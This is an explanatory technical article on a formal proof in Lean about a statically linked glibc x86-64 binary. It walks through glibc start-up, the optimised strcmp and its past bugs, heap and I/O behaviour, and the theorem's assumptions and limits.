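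Roessle and colleagues' model, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, covers 1,625 instruction variants. They tested 886 of these, slightly more than half, by running 6,630 cases of each on a real processor and checking by proof in Isabelle whether the model gives the same results. Most of the untested variants involved floating-point operations that the model leaves partly unspecified, or were optimised duplicates of another variant. Only two of the tested variants failed, one of them the `movsd` instruction that clears half a register.

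These models can quickly become outdated. The K model describes Intel's Haswell generation, which came before AVX-512. It also no longer matches K's current syntax, according to a note in K Framework's *X86-64-semantics*. *libLISA* (2024) concluded that there was still no complete and trustworthy model of x86-64.

To prove a theorem about one program, Zellic needs correct rules only for the instructions that the program can reach. A reviewer would want to know how Zellic compared each rule with a real processor. A manufacturer can go further than testing and prove that its processor follows the rules. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done for designs by the company Centaur. An outside firm cannot prove this about a commercial processor whose design is secret.

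### Is Zellic's proof the first?

The word-count proof from 2014 is the closest of these to Zellic's and uses the same general method. It covers 64-bit x86 machine code, system calls and every permitted input. Its authors called it the first mechanical proof about an ordinary x86 program that makes system calls.

But the word-count program contains no glibc code. The original version, from a well-known textbook, used the library function `getchar`. The model could not run glibc's `getchar` because it did not support AVX, a vector extension older than AVX-512. Goel and colleagues replaced `getchar` with a short function of their own that reads one byte at a time through a Linux system call. Their theorem starts at the program's own first instruction, after any library start-up. The model supported system calls for files, but not the ones glibc uses to obtain memory or end the process.

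The other work covers less of a process. Hamlen and colleagues verified real glibc code, but only single functions. Roessle and colleagues verified a floating-point function of 157 lines of assembly, and say that calls to library functions would need a more advanced memory model. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a short loop adds the numbers from 1 to *N*. Their model has no decoder for machine code, and when their test programs called library functions such as `malloc`, it used definitions written in K instead of the library's instructions. The recent proofs by Anthropic and by Chaudhuri and colleagues are for RISC-V and ARM.

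Zellic's claim therefore holds up against all of these. The claim is narrow, but glibc is a real obstacle, and a single glibc function stopped the word-count project. However, the word-count theorem specifies exactly what the program calculates, whereas Leip describes the result for the glibc binary as a security property, which can leave much of a program's output unspecified.

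## What a glibc program does from execve to exit_group

Another program, usually a shell, starts the greeting program by making the system call `execve` with the path of its binary. Before the greeting program's own code begins at `main`, glibc sets up everything that `fgets` and `printf` rely on. The steps below are typical of recent glibc versions, but some details vary between versions.

### What Linux prepares

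`execve` replaces the memory of the process. Linux maps the binary's instructions and data at the addresses that the ELF file specifies, adds a stack, and sets `rip` to the program's entry point. `rsp` holds the address of the top of the stack, where Linux has put the program's arguments and some facts about the machine. If someone starts the greeting program as `./greet` with one environment variable (a named setting that a process inherits from its parent), the stack might begin like this:

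| Address | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `rsp` | 1 | number of arguments, counting the program's name |
| `rsp` + 8 | address of "./greet" | the only argument |
| `rsp` + 16 | 0 | end of the arguments |
| `rsp` + 24 | address of "LANG=C" | the environment variable |
| `rsp` + 32 | 0 | end of the environment |
| `rsp` + 40 | 6, then 4096 | size of a memory page |
| `rsp` + 56 | 25, then an address | location of 16 random bytes |
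| `rsp` + 72 | 33, then an address | location of the vDSO |
| `rsp` + 88 | 0, then 0 | end of the list |

The pairs of numbers from `rsp` + 40 onwards are the auxiliary vector, which usually has about twenty entries. To find it, glibc has to read past the environment. With *n* arguments, the environment begins at `rsp` + 16 + 8*n*, but its length isn't stored anywhere, so glibc reads one address after another until it reaches a 0. Proving that this loop ends requires the model's initial state to guarantee that the 0 is there.

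The vDSO is a small library that Linux maps into each process, mainly so that programs can read the clock without a system call. Its code comes from the kernel rather than the binary, so it may differ between kernels. Zellic's theorem therefore assumes either the exact vDSO image from the test system or no vDSO.

Linux normally places the stack, the heap and the vDSO at random addresses to make attacks harder. A proof can treat these addresses as variables and use only general facts about them, for example that the regions don't overlap. The binary's own instructions are always at the same addresses.

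The entry point, `_start`, has about a dozen instructions. It passes the arguments, the address of `main` and the value in `rdx` to a glibc function, `__libc_start_main`. By convention, `rdx` may contain the address of a function for the process to call at exit. Dynamic linking uses this, but for a static program Linux sets `rdx` to 0. If a model left the initial value of `rdx` unspecified, some of its runs would jump to an arbitrary address at exit, and almost no useful property would hold for all runs.

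### Choosing routines for the processor

`__libc_start_main` soon reads the tunables, settings that change how glibc behaves without recompiling it. They normally come from the environment variable `GLIBC_TUNABLES`. For example, `glibc.cpu.hwcaps=-AVX512VL` makes glibc ignore one group of vector instructions and pick a different `strcmp`. Other tunables change how glibc manages the heap.

Zellic assumes that there are no tunables. That is easy to arrange on a machine the user controls, but it may become harder to check. According to *glibc 2.44* (2026), the July release added `/etc/tunables.conf`, which lets an administrator set tunables for the whole system. Leip links to the source of version 2.43, so anyone moving the proof to a newer glibc would have to check whether the assumption must also cover this file.

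Next, glibc identifies the processor with the `cpuid` instruction. The program puts a query number into `eax` and, for some queries, a second number into `ecx`. The processor returns the result in four registers. For query 7 with second number 0, bit 5 of `ebx` indicates AVX2 and bit 31 indicates AVX512VL. glibc also checks whether the operating system has enabled the vector registers, and reads the processor's cache sizes, which later affect how glibc copies large blocks of memory.

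The result of `cpuid` depends on the machine, while most instructions' results depend only on the state of the process. The theorem therefore assumes the specific CPU of Zellic's development virtual machine, and the proof would not reveal bugs that occur only on other processors. For example, Sourceware, the site that hosts glibc's development, lists an August 2026 report that glibc makes one `cpuid` query without checking whether the processor supports it.

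glibc uses the answers to choose between several versions of `strcmp`, `memcpy` and similar routines. The output of a glibc test from 2021, in a bug report on Sourceware, lists six versions of `strcmp`. The mechanism for choosing is IFUNC, short for "indirect function". For each such routine, the binary contains a slot for an address and a small function called a resolver. During start-up, glibc runs every resolver and stores the address it returns in the slot. Later calls jump to the address in the slot. In simplified form, the resolver for `strcmp` is:

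```
if the processor has AVX2, BMI2 and fast unaligned loads:
    if it also has AVX512VL and AVX512BW:
        return the EVEX version
    otherwise, in most cases:
        return an AVX2 version
otherwise:
    return an older version
```

EVEX is the instruction format that AVX-512 introduced. Because the theorem fixes the processor, each resolver has only one possible result, and the proof needs to cover only one version of each routine. But the proof must also show that each slot receives the right address and that nothing overwrites it before a call. Otherwise, the process could jump to instructions the proof doesn't cover.

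The order of these steps matters. Code that runs before IFUNC resolution, including the code that reads the tunables, can't use the ordinary `strcmp` because its slot isn't ready. The resolvers run before glibc has set up thread-local storage, and a bug report titled "IFUNC resolvers do not see static TLS initialization" was still active on Sourceware at the end of August 2026. A proof that follows a binary's actual instructions in order catches any place where that binary uses a slot or thread-local storage too early.

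### Thread-local storage

Some variables, such as `errno`, need a separate copy in each thread. `errno` records the reason for the latest error, so if two threads shared it, one could read the other's error. glibc keeps such variables in thread-local storage (TLS), which even a single-threaded program needs.

To set up thread-local storage, glibc reads its size and initial contents from the ELF file, obtains a block of memory from Linux, and copies the contents there. It then calls `arch_prctl` to store the block's address as the base of a special register, `fs`. An instruction that reads `fs:[40]` reads memory 40 bytes past that base. The model must therefore include the base in its state and add it to the address in every such instruction.

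Position 40 holds a random number called the stack canary. Many compilers insert code that copies the canary onto the stack when a function starts and compares the copy with the original before the function returns. If a program writes past the end of an array on the stack, it usually changes the copy, and the process stops before an attacker can exploit the error. glibc takes the canary from the 16 random bytes Linux supplied and sets one of its eight bytes to zero, which leaves 2⁵⁶ possible values. The proof can represent all of them with a variable *c*. It then has to show that the copy still equals *c* at the end of the function, so it must account for every address the function may have written to.

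During start-up, glibc also makes several system calls that have little to do with the program's purpose. It typically registers the thread with the kernel, reads the stack size limit, and looks up the binary's path. The results don't affect the greeting, but the model needs a rule for each call, or no run would reach `main`.

glibc also searches the vDSO for its clock functions, even in a program that never reads the clock. It looks them up by name and uses `strcmp` to compare the names. This search alone requires a proof to deal with the optimised string comparison.

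### How glibc compares two strings

`strcmp` returns 0 if two strings are equal, a negative number if the first comes earlier in byte order, and a positive number if it comes later. The musl version is essentially two lines of C:

```c
while (*s == *t && *s) { s++; t++; }
return *(unsigned char *)s - *(unsigned char *)t;
```

The loop advances through both strings until the bytes differ or it reaches the zero byte that ends the first string. The function then subtracts one current byte from the other. These two lines compile to only 14 RISC-V instructions.

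The EVEX version needs 316. According to the comments in the source code of the GNU C Library, it compares 32 bytes at a time, which is half the width of an AVX-512 register. If neither string is close to the end of a memory page, the routine begins as follows:

1. Load 32 bytes of the first string, *s*, into a vector register.
2. Set bit *i* of a first mask to 1 if *s*[*i*] is not zero.
3. Set bit *i* of a second mask to 1 if bit *i* of the first mask is 1 and *s*[*i*] = *t*[*i*], where *t* is the second string.
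4. Copy the second mask into an ordinary 32-bit register and add 1.
5. If the result is 0, continue with the next 32 bytes. Otherwise, find the position *j* of the lowest bit that is 1, and return *s*[*j*] − *t*[*j*].

Suppose *s* is "cat" and *t* is "car". Each string takes up four bytes, including the zero at the end, and the other 28 bytes of each load are whatever comes next in memory.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 31 |
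|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | c | a | t | 0 | unknown |
| *t* | c | a | r | 0 | unknown |
| First mask (*s* is not zero) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | unknown |
| Second mask (also equal) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

Position 0 is the lowest bit of the mask, so the mask as a number is 3 + 16*g*, where *g* represents the 28 unknown bits. Adding 1 gives 4 + 16*g*, whose lowest 1 bit is at position 2 whatever *g* is. The character codes of "t" and "r" are 116 and 114, so the routine returns 116 − 114 = 2, which correctly places "cat" after "car".

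If both strings are "cat", position 2 matches too, and the mask is 7 + 16*g*. Adding 1 gives 8 + 16*g*, whose lowest 1 is at position 3. Both strings have a zero byte there, so the routine returns 0 − 0 = 0. Without the first mask, the two zero bytes would count as a match, and the routine would go on to compare the unrelated bytes after the strings.

The general rule behind step 4 is a short lemma. Let *m* be a 32-bit mask that contains at least one 0, and let *j* be the position of its lowest 0. All the bits below *j* are 1, so for some number *h*

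*m* = 2^(*j*+1) · *h* + (2^*j* − 1)

and therefore

*m* + 1 = 2^(*j*+1) · *h* + 2^*j*

The lowest 1 in *m* + 1 is at position *j*. The number *h* contains all the bits above *j*, so the lemma also shows that the bytes after the strings cannot affect the result. If all 32 bytes match, *m* contains no 0 and equals 2³² − 1. Adding 1 then wraps the register around to 0, and the routine continues.

If the first 128 bytes match and do not include the end of the string, the routine enters a loop that handles 128 bytes at a time. It loads four vectors from the first string and takes the smallest of the four bytes at each position. That minimum is 0 exactly when at least one of the four bytes is 0, so a single test detects the end of the string anywhere in the 128 bytes. A similar combination detects a difference between the strings. The routine works out which of the four vectors contains the end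 or the difference only after it has detected one. A proof needs another lemma for each such shortcut, to show that it gives the same answer as the two lines of C.

### Reading near the end of a page

Linux grants access to memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. If "cat" and its terminating zero byte occupy the last four bytes of a page, a 32-byte load from the start of the string also reads 28 bytes of the next page. The process crashes if it isn't allowed to read that page. The musl version avoids this problem because it stops at the zero byte.

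The EVEX version tests for the danger before its first load. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the two strings within their pages, from 0 to 4095. The routine combines them with the bitwise operation OR, in which a bit of the result is 1 if it is 1 in either number, and takes the fast path if

(*a* OR *b*) ≤ 4096 − 128 = 3968

The result of OR is never smaller than either of its inputs, so if the test passes, both *a* and *b* are at most 3968, and the next 128 bytes of each string lie within one page. The test sometimes rejects strings that would be safe. With *a* = 2048 and *b* = 1984, both strings are far from the end of a page, but the OR is 4032. The routine then takes a slower path unnecessarily, but this does no harm. So a proof only has to show that passing the test guarantees safe loads.

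In the loop, the routine rounds the address of the first string down to a multiple of 128. Since the page size, 4,096 bytes, is a multiple of 128, no 128-byte group from that string can cross into another page. The second string may be at any distance from the first, so the routine tracks how far its position in the second string is from the next page boundary and leaves the loop when that position gets too close.

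Near a page boundary, the routine can read a vector that begins before the bytes it needs and ignore the extra ones. Suppose ten relevant bytes remain on a page, starting at position 4086. A load from position 4064 ends at the end of the page, and the lowest 22 bits of the mask belong to earlier bytes. The real code is more complicated because it handles two strings at different positions.

This part of the code has caused bugs. In late 2021, a change to the EVEX version broke the build of OpenJDK, an implementation of Java, on Fedora Linux. The report on Sourceware shows that the developer H.J. Lu ran the AVX2 and EVEX versions side by side and stopped the program when their results differed. This happened with two long file paths that had different endings. The EVEX version returned 0, so it treated two different files as the same.

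The cause was the addition in step 4. Near a page boundary, some of the lowest mask bits were irrelevant and could be 0 without indicating a difference. An eight-bit example, written from position 0 upwards, shows what goes wrong when the first two bits are irrelevant and the first real difference is at position 4:

| Operation | Eight bits | Without the first two | Position of the first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
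| Original mask | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | |
| Add 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 (bytes match) |
| Invert every bit | 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 2 (bytes differ) |

Adding 1 changes only an irrelevant bit, so the routine treats the first matching pair of bytes as the first difference, subtracts one from the other and returns 0. Inverting every bit instead gives the right position, and the developers made this fix in December 2021. Meanwhile, an emergency patch in AlmaLinux's *x86_64* stopped glibc from selecting the EVEX comparison routines.

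`strncmp`, which compares strings only up to a given length, had similar problems. According to another report on Sourceware, its EVEX and AVX2 versions did not mask off the bits from before the start of a string. `strcmp` already masked them, and the developers described the omission as an oversight. *Off by one error in __strncmp_avx2*, an older report by dpmendenhall, describes a crash when both strings lie at page boundaries and the length is exactly 128.

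These bugs depend on the strings' addresses as well as their text, so a test with the right strings can still miss them. A proof that `strcmp` is correct for all readable strings at all addresses would rule them out. A proof about one process may need less, because fixing the vDSO image and the binary also fixes the names that the search compares, and the proof could cover only those comparisons. The general proof takes more work but can be reused for other programs.

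### How much start-up adds to the proof

Leip estimates that for plain C programs, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as musl on RISC-V. Instructions are distinct if they are at different addresses, so a loop of ten instructions counts as ten however many times it repeats. This count indicates the size of a proof better than the total number of steps does, because a proof can usually handle all repetitions of a loop together.

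The comparison changes both the library and the processor family. Compilers usually produce broadly similar numbers of x86 and RISC-V instructions from the same simple source code, so most of the difference probably comes from glibc. musl has no tunables and does not choose between versions of `strcmp` for different processors. Moving to RISC-V while keeping glibc might not help for long, since *glibc 2.44* reports new vector versions of `strcmp`, `memcpy` and other routines for RISC-V.

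Ten times as many instructions could take more or less than ten times as much work. Much of the start-up code is the same in every static program built with the same glibc, so Zellic may be able to reuse a large part of the proof. But an instruction in the EVEX `strcmp` is likely to take more effort than one in musl's simple loop.

### Heap memory

After start-up, glibc calls `main`. The greeting program keeps `name` on the stack, but many programs also need memory whose size is determined only at run time. They call the library function `malloc`, which allocates this memory from an area called the heap. `fgets` and `printf` also use `malloc` for their buffers.

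`malloc` usually uses `brk`, which moves the end of the heap, to obtain a large area of memory that it divides into blocks, so it doesn't need a system call for every request. By default, the first area is about 132 kibibytes. For requests of 128 kibibytes or more, glibc normally uses `mmap`, which creates a separate region of memory.

Each block from the heap begins with an eight-byte header containing its size. On 64-bit x86, the size of a block for a request of *n* bytes is

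size(*n*) = max(32, 16 · ⌈(*n* + 8) / 16⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A request for 100 bytes produces a block of 112 bytes, of which the program can use 104. When the program later frees the block, glibc adds it to a list of free blocks and stores the links of that list inside the freed memory itself.

A caller of `malloc` relies on the new block being readable and writable and not overlapping any other block in use. A proof of this has to show that the headers and lists are correct after every operation, whatever order the program allocates and frees memory in. The guarantee also depends on the program. If the program writes 112 bytes into the block above, it overwrites the next header, and `malloc` may later hand out memory that is already in use. According to a September 2026 request on Sourceware, `calloc`, a variant of `malloc` that zeroes the new memory, takes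 the number of bytes to clear from the header instead of the size the program asked for, so a wrong header could make it erase another block.

Zellic assumes that the kernel never refuses `brk` or `mmap`. Without this assumption, glibc could fail to obtain memory for thread-local storage and stop before `main`, or `malloc` could fail later and return 0. A program that doesn't check the result would then try to use memory at address 0. Running out of memory is unusual on a desktop computer but quite possible on a server with strict memory limits, so the assumption excludes some runs that matter in practice.

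### Input and output

`fgets` takes at most seven characters, but glibc reads more than that to avoid frequent system calls. It usually requests a whole buffer, often 4,096 bytes when the input is a file. If the file contains "Ada" and "Grace" on separate lines, a single `read` may return all ten bytes, including the two newline characters. `fgets` takes the first four, and the other six stay in the buffer for later.

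A proof has to connect the program's view of the input with the kernel's. One way is to show that the following equation holds after every library call, where "+" joins sequences of bytes:

whole input = bytes the program has used + bytes in the buffer + bytes still in the kernel

If glibc lost or repeated a byte when refilling the buffer, the equation would no longer hold.

glibc also buffers output. If standard output is a terminal, glibc normally writes the buffer out at each newline; if it is a file, glibc waits until the buffer is full or the program ends. For "Ada", `fgets` stores the newline along with the name, so `printf` sends the greeting to a terminal immediately. For a forty-letter name, `fgets` stores only the first seven letters and no newline, so the greeting stays in the buffer until the program exits. A specification requiring `printf` to write the text before it returns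 would therefore be false for some inputs.

The `write` system call can also accept only part of the text. If glibc passes it 12 bytes and the kernel accepts five, glibc calls `write` again with the other seven, and continues until nothing is left or the kernel reports an error. This is a problem for any theorem that all runs end, because if the model allows `write` to accept 0 bytes every time, it contains a run in which glibc repeats the call forever. Linux is unlikely to do this with an ordinary file, but either the rule for `write` has to exclude it explicitly or the theorem has to allow for it.

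### Leaving the process

When `main` returns, glibc calls `exit` with its result. `exit` first runs the functions that the program or library has registered for this moment, starting with the latest. glibc does not store their addresses directly, because an attacker who could overwrite one would control where the process jumps. If *f* is the address and *g* is a random number from thread-local storage, glibc stores

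*e* = rotl₁₇(*f* ⊕ *g*)

Here ⊕ is the bitwise operation XOR, and rotl₁₇ moves every bit 17 places to the left, with bits that leave at one end returning at the other. To recover the address, glibc rotates *e* back and applies XOR again:

rotr₁₇(*e*) ⊕ *g* = (*f* ⊕ *g*) ⊕ *g* = *f*

This holds for every *g*, so the proof does not depend on the value of the random number. It must still show that *e* and *g* have not changed since start-up, which again requires accounting for everything the program may have written to memory.

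`exit` then writes out any text still in the output buffer. If this `write` fails, glibc ignores the error and keeps the exit status `main` returned. The greeting program can therefore print nothing and still report success with status 0. A specification that takes status 0 as evidence of complete output would be wrong.

Finally, glibc calls `exit_group`, which ends all the process's threads and passes the status to Linux. The parent process can normally see only the lowest eight bits of the status, so a result of 256 looks the same as 0. `exit_group` never returns on a real system. The binary has a `hlt` instruction after it, and executing that would crash an ordinary program, so the model's rule for `exit_group` has to end the run at the system call.

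## What the theorem says and what it assumes

Leip describes the main result as a proof of "a meaningful security property" of one ELF binary. Under certain assumptions about the machine and the kernel, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may instead get stuck or crash in glibc's start-up code, but the theorem limits what the process can do before then, including what it can write to standard output.

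The following program is an invented illustration, not the one Zellic verified:

```c
int main(void) {
    char *pin = malloc(16);
    if (fgets(pin, 16, stdin) && strcmp(pin, "4071\n") == 0)
        puts("open");
    else
        puts("closed");
    return 0;
}
```

The program obtains 16 bytes of heap memory, reads a line into them, and prints "open" if the line is 4071 and "closed" otherwise. (`\n` is the newline, which `fgets` stores with the line.) The security property is that it never prints "open" without the right PIN. A theorem of the kind Leip describes would then be:

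for every run *r*: A(*r*) ⟹ (M(*r*) and E(*r*)) or (not M(*r*) and S(*r*))

- A(*r*): the run satisfies the assumptions.
- M(*r*): the run reaches `main`.
- E(*r*): the process exits with status 0, and its output contains "open" only if its input begins with "4071" and a newline.
- S(*r*): the process gets stuck or crashes during start-up and has written nothing to standard output.

E and S are specific to the PIN program. The table shows which runs the theorem would permit.

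| Run | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| The input is 4071, and the process prints "open" and exits | yes |
| The input is 1234, and the process prints "open" and exits | no |
| The input is 4071, but the disk is full, so the process prints nothing and exits | yes |
| The process crashes during start-up and has printed nothing | yes |
| The process prints "open" during start-up and then crashes | no |
| The process crashes after reaching `main` | no |
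| The process reaches `main` and then loops forever | no |

Read strictly, Leip's description rules out a run that loops forever during start-up, because such a run neither reaches `main` nor gets stuck or crashes. But the description is informal, so it is weak evidence that the theorem rules out such a run, and the Lean statement is the place to check.

### What "every run" covers

Each run of the PIN program corresponds to one choice of the input, the sizes of the pieces in which the kernel delivers it, any errors, the positions of the stack and heap, and the 16 random bytes that Linux supplies.

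When somebody enters the right PIN, the kernel may deliver the five bytes all at once or in several pieces. Each of the four gaps between bytes may or may not be a split, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to deliver them. The random bytes have 2¹²⁸ possible values. A model that allows every delivery and every random value therefore has at least 2¹³² runs for this one input, or about 5 × 10³⁹.

Most of these runs differ in ways that shouldn't affect the output, but a bug can make the output depend on those differences. A program that called `read` directly and compared whatever arrived first would reject the right PIN whenever the kernel delivered "40" first and "71" later. A tester at a keyboard would probably never see this, because a terminal normally delivers the whole line at once.

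### Why permitting early crashes weakens the theorem

A stronger theorem would require every run to reach `main` and finish correctly:

for every run *r*: A(*r*) ⟹ M(*r*) and E(*r*)

Goel and colleagues proved a result of this stronger kind for their word-count program, although they did not have to deal with library start-up. The weaker version would be true even of a binary whose first instruction is invalid, because every run would crash before printing anything and no PIN, right or wrong, would open the lock.

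A gap in the model could have the same effect, by leaving every run stuck during start-up. To rule this out, one can prove that at least one permitted run reaches `main`:

there is a run *r* with A(*r*) and M(*r*)

This is much easier than the main theorem, because the prover can pick one input and one set of kernel responses and calculate each step. It still wouldn't show that start-up always succeeds.

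Permitting early crashes avoids extra assumptions. glibc deliberately stops the process if the kernel rejects certain start-up requests, such as the one that sets the base of `fs`, so a stronger theorem that ruled out early crashes would need an assumption for each of these requests. Permitting the crash seems the better choice for a security property, since a process that stops before `main` has not yet handled any secrets or user input. But the theorem does not exclude an unexplained crash at start-up, which would be a serious failure for a server that has to stay available.

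### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, the process never prints "open" for the wrong PIN. A violation is visible after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the process printing "open" after the right PIN. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen.

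The theorem Leip describes contains both a safety property, the limit on output during start-up, and a liveness property, the requirement that every run ends after reaching `main`. E likewise combines a safety property about "open" with the requirement that the process exits. E does not require the right PIN to work, so a program that exits without printing anything would satisfy it. Adding that requirement would make the theorem false unless it also assumed that the kernel accepts the output.

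To prove a safety property, one usually finds a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the bad event. Proving that a process ends instead requires a limit on how long it can continue. In the PIN program, `fgets` accepts at most 15 characters. Each `read` either supplies at least one more character or makes `fgets` stop because the input has ended or an error has occurred, so `fgets` makes at most 15 `read` calls. Every other loop the process can enter, including those in glibc, needs a similar argument.

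Such a limit counts steps rather than time. If the model treats `read` as a single step, that step finishes even when the user never types anything, but the real process waits forever. A proof that the process ends then depends on the kernel eventually returning from every system call.

### The processor and the vDSO

The program may still work correctly on a machine where an assumption is false, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. So for each assumption, it is useful to ask whether the program's owner can make it true and whether an attacker can make it false.

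The theorem assumes the specific processor of Zellic's development virtual machine. Virtualisation software controls what `cpuid` returns in a virtual machine, so the assumption covers that software's settings as well as the physical chip. Someone with a different machine can often configure a virtual processor to match, as long as the physical one supports the same instructions. If the assumption fixes every `cpuid` result, though, the theorem does not apply even to a chip that supports the same instructions but has a different cache size.

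To cover other processors, Zellic would have to prove that every version of a routine satisfies the same specification. For `strcmp`, with six versions *v*₁ to *v*₆, the proof would need two facts:

for every permitted processor *c*: resolver(*c*) is one of *v*₁, …, *v*₆

for each *i* from 1 to 6: *v*ᵢ compares strings correctly

The rest of the proof could then use `strcmp` without knowing which version runs. With six versions of `strcmp` and, say, eight of `memcpy`, Zellic would need one proof per version, 14 in total, rather than one for each of the 48 combinations. The model would also need rules for every instruction these versions use.

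The theorem assumes that the vDSO image is either the one on Zellic's test system or absent. A kernel update can replace the image. An administrator can satisfy the assumption on any kernel by starting Linux with the vDSO disabled, but this makes reading the clock slower.

A more general theorem would cover every well-formed vDSO. Zellic would have to define "well-formed", prove that glibc's search through the vDSO image always ends and never reads outside it, and prove `strcmp` correct for arbitrary names. If the program never reads the clock, the proof can ignore what the vDSO's functions do, because the process never calls them.

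### Memory, tunables and interference

The proof assumes that the kernel never refuses `brk` or `mmap`, which can hide a bug. The PIN program doesn't check the result of `malloc`, so it could crash after reaching `main` if the kernel refused one of these calls. The theorem rules out such a crash only for runs where the kernel never refuses them, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

An attacker can sometimes cause a refusal. A process inherits its resource limits from its parent, so whoever starts the program can set a low memory limit first. This is most dangerous for programs such as `sudo`, which run with more privileges than the user who starts them.

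Without the assumption, the theorem's wording would need little change to cover failures during start-up, since it already permits crashes there. Once `main` starts, however, the proof would need a second case for every call to `malloc`, in which the allocation fails. The proof for the PIN program would fail in that case and reveal the missing check.

A local attacker could also try to violate the assumption that no tunables are set. In October 2023, the security firm Qualys disclosed a buffer overflow in glibc's code for reading `GLIBC_TUNABLES`. By setting the variable to a malicious value, an ordinary user could gain full control of machines running several major Linux distributions. Because the theorem assumes no tunables, it does not cover runs in which such an attack happens. To cover them, Zellic would have to prove that glibc reads any possible setting safely, and then verify the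 heap code for all the values a setting can take.

Leip also assumes that "nothing from outside interferes with the process". Interference here means influence that bypasses system calls, as when a debugger changes the process's memory or a faulty memory chip flips a bit. Other programs can still influence the process through the results of its system calls, for instance by changing a file while the process reads it, but a rule that lets `read` return any bytes already covers this. Excluding debuggers is a minor limitation, because on a typical system anyone able to attach one already controls the process. Excluding hardware faults is a more serious one, but no model of a correctly working processor covers them.

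Leip's list ends with "a couple of other such conditions". These conditions are also part of the theorem, so anyone who wants to rely on the theorem has to read the full list in Lean.

### Signals

A signal is a notification that the kernel can deliver to a process between any two instructions. For example, if the user presses Ctrl-C, the kernel normally ends the process. The assumption about outside interference seems to exclude signals from other processes, but a process can also trigger a signal itself. If the PIN program's output goes to another program that has already closed its end of the connection, `write` triggers the signal SIGPIPE, which by default ends the process. A model must include this outcome unless the theorem excludes it.

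Signals that only end the process would be fairly easy to add. Each state would have one more possible next state, in which the process has ended. Safety properties would still hold, because cutting a run short cannot introduce a bad event. The requirement about how runs end would have to change, since a process killed by a signal does not exit with status 0.

Programs can also register a handler, a function that runs when a signal arrives. The kernel interrupts the program, saves its registers on the stack, and resumes it after the handler returns. If the signal arrives while `malloc` is halfway through changing its list of free blocks, the list is inconsistent while the handler runs. A proof about `malloc` that allows for handlers must therefore consider the state after every instruction, not just whether the list is correct when the function returns, or else show that no handler ever touches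 the heap.

### Position-independent programs

Zellic's model covers only programs that load at a fixed address. Many Linux distributions instead build position-independent executables (PIEs) by default, which Linux loads at a random address so that attackers can't know in advance where the code is. A typical setting allows 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible positions.

A proof can represent the random base address by a variable *B*. Most instructions need little change, because they refer to data by its distance from the next instruction. If the next instruction is at *B* + *i* and the data is *d* bytes further on, the data's address is

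(*B* + *i*) + *d* = *B* + (*i* + *d*)

so the instruction finds the same data for every *B*. Some data, such as a table of function addresses, contains absolute addresses that depend on *B*. When a static PIE starts, glibc goes through a list of these places and adds *B* to each stored offset. The proof would have to cover this extra start-up code.

With fixed addresses, Lean can check whether two memory locations differ by comparing two numbers. With a variable base, it has to compare expressions, and the proof must also show that no address wraps around. *Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly* (Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran, 2024) describes a method that may help. It translates position-independent binaries into assembly with labels in place of addresses, in a way that can be proved correct. A proof about the labeled assembly wouldn't depend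 on where Linux loads the program.

This is probably the easiest major restriction to remove. For now, the owner of a PIE must rebuild it without a standard defence to benefit from the theorem. That may be acceptable if the theorem rules out the memory errors the defence is meant to contain, but only for runs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Dynamic linking

Anthropic's proofs cover RISC-V and musl, but it acknowledges that most people run the libraries it verified on x86 or ARM and link them dynamically against glibc. Zellic's work addresses x86 and glibc but not dynamic linking, so most programs on an ordinary Linux system are outside its scope.

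A dynamically linked program starts in several stages:

1. Linux loads the binary and a separate program, the dynamic loader, and starts the loader.
2. The loader reads the names of the required libraries from the binary, then finds, opens and maps their files.
3. The loader looks up functions such as `puts` by name and writes their addresses into a table in memory.
4. The loader jumps to the program's entry point.

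The proof would have to cover all the loader's code, and the model would need rules for opening and mapping files. Writing the correct addresses into memory is called relocation. *Formal Verification of ELF Relocations* (Urban, 2025), an undergraduate dissertation at Cambridge, is about verifying this step.

The theorem would also need assumptions about files other than the binary. The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes the loader load an extra library first. If an attacker supplied one whose `strcmp` always returned 0, a PIN program that called `strcmp` would print "open" for any line. Even without an attacker, an ordinary glibc update would replace the library, and the theorem would still describe the old one. Many programs share the same library file, though, so Zellic could prove its functions correct once and use the results for all of them.

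### Threads and memory order

Threads share memory, and the instructions of two threads that each take 100 steps can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways. Proofs avoid listing every order by showing, for example, that only the thread holding a particular lock can change certain data. Zellic would also need rules for the system calls that create threads and make them wait, and proofs about the locks inside `malloc` and the input and output functions.

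Even considering every order is not enough on x86. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 0 in memory, and two processor cores execute the following:

| | Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | write 1 to *x* | write 1 to *y* |
| Then | read *y* | read *x* |

The four operations can run in six orders that keep each core's own operations in sequence. In all six, at least one core reads 1, because the last operation is a read that comes after both writes. But on a real x86 processor, both cores can read 0, because each core may hold its write in a private queue, called a store buffer, and read the other variable before the write reaches memory.

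*The scourge of x86 emulation*, by the developers of FEX-Emu, which runs x86 programs on ARM, gives a simpler rule of thumb, that a write becomes visible to the other processors when it occurs. It also mentions "a bit of nuance", which a proof about threads has to handle exactly. The model can do so by adding a store buffer for each core to the state. A core writes to its own buffer and, when reading, checks that buffer before memory. At any time, the oldest write in a buffer may move to memory. Special instructions make a core wait until its buffer is empty.

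ARM allows more memory reordering than x86, whose ordering rules FEX-Emu describes as among the strictest. This makes x86 easier to verify in one respect, but only if the model includes threads.

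## How the proofs are written and checked

In projects like Zellic's, AI models write the proofs, experts decide on the execution model and the theorem's wording, and Lean's kernel (its small checking core) accepts or rejects each proof. Leip says "no human needs to look at" the finished proofs.

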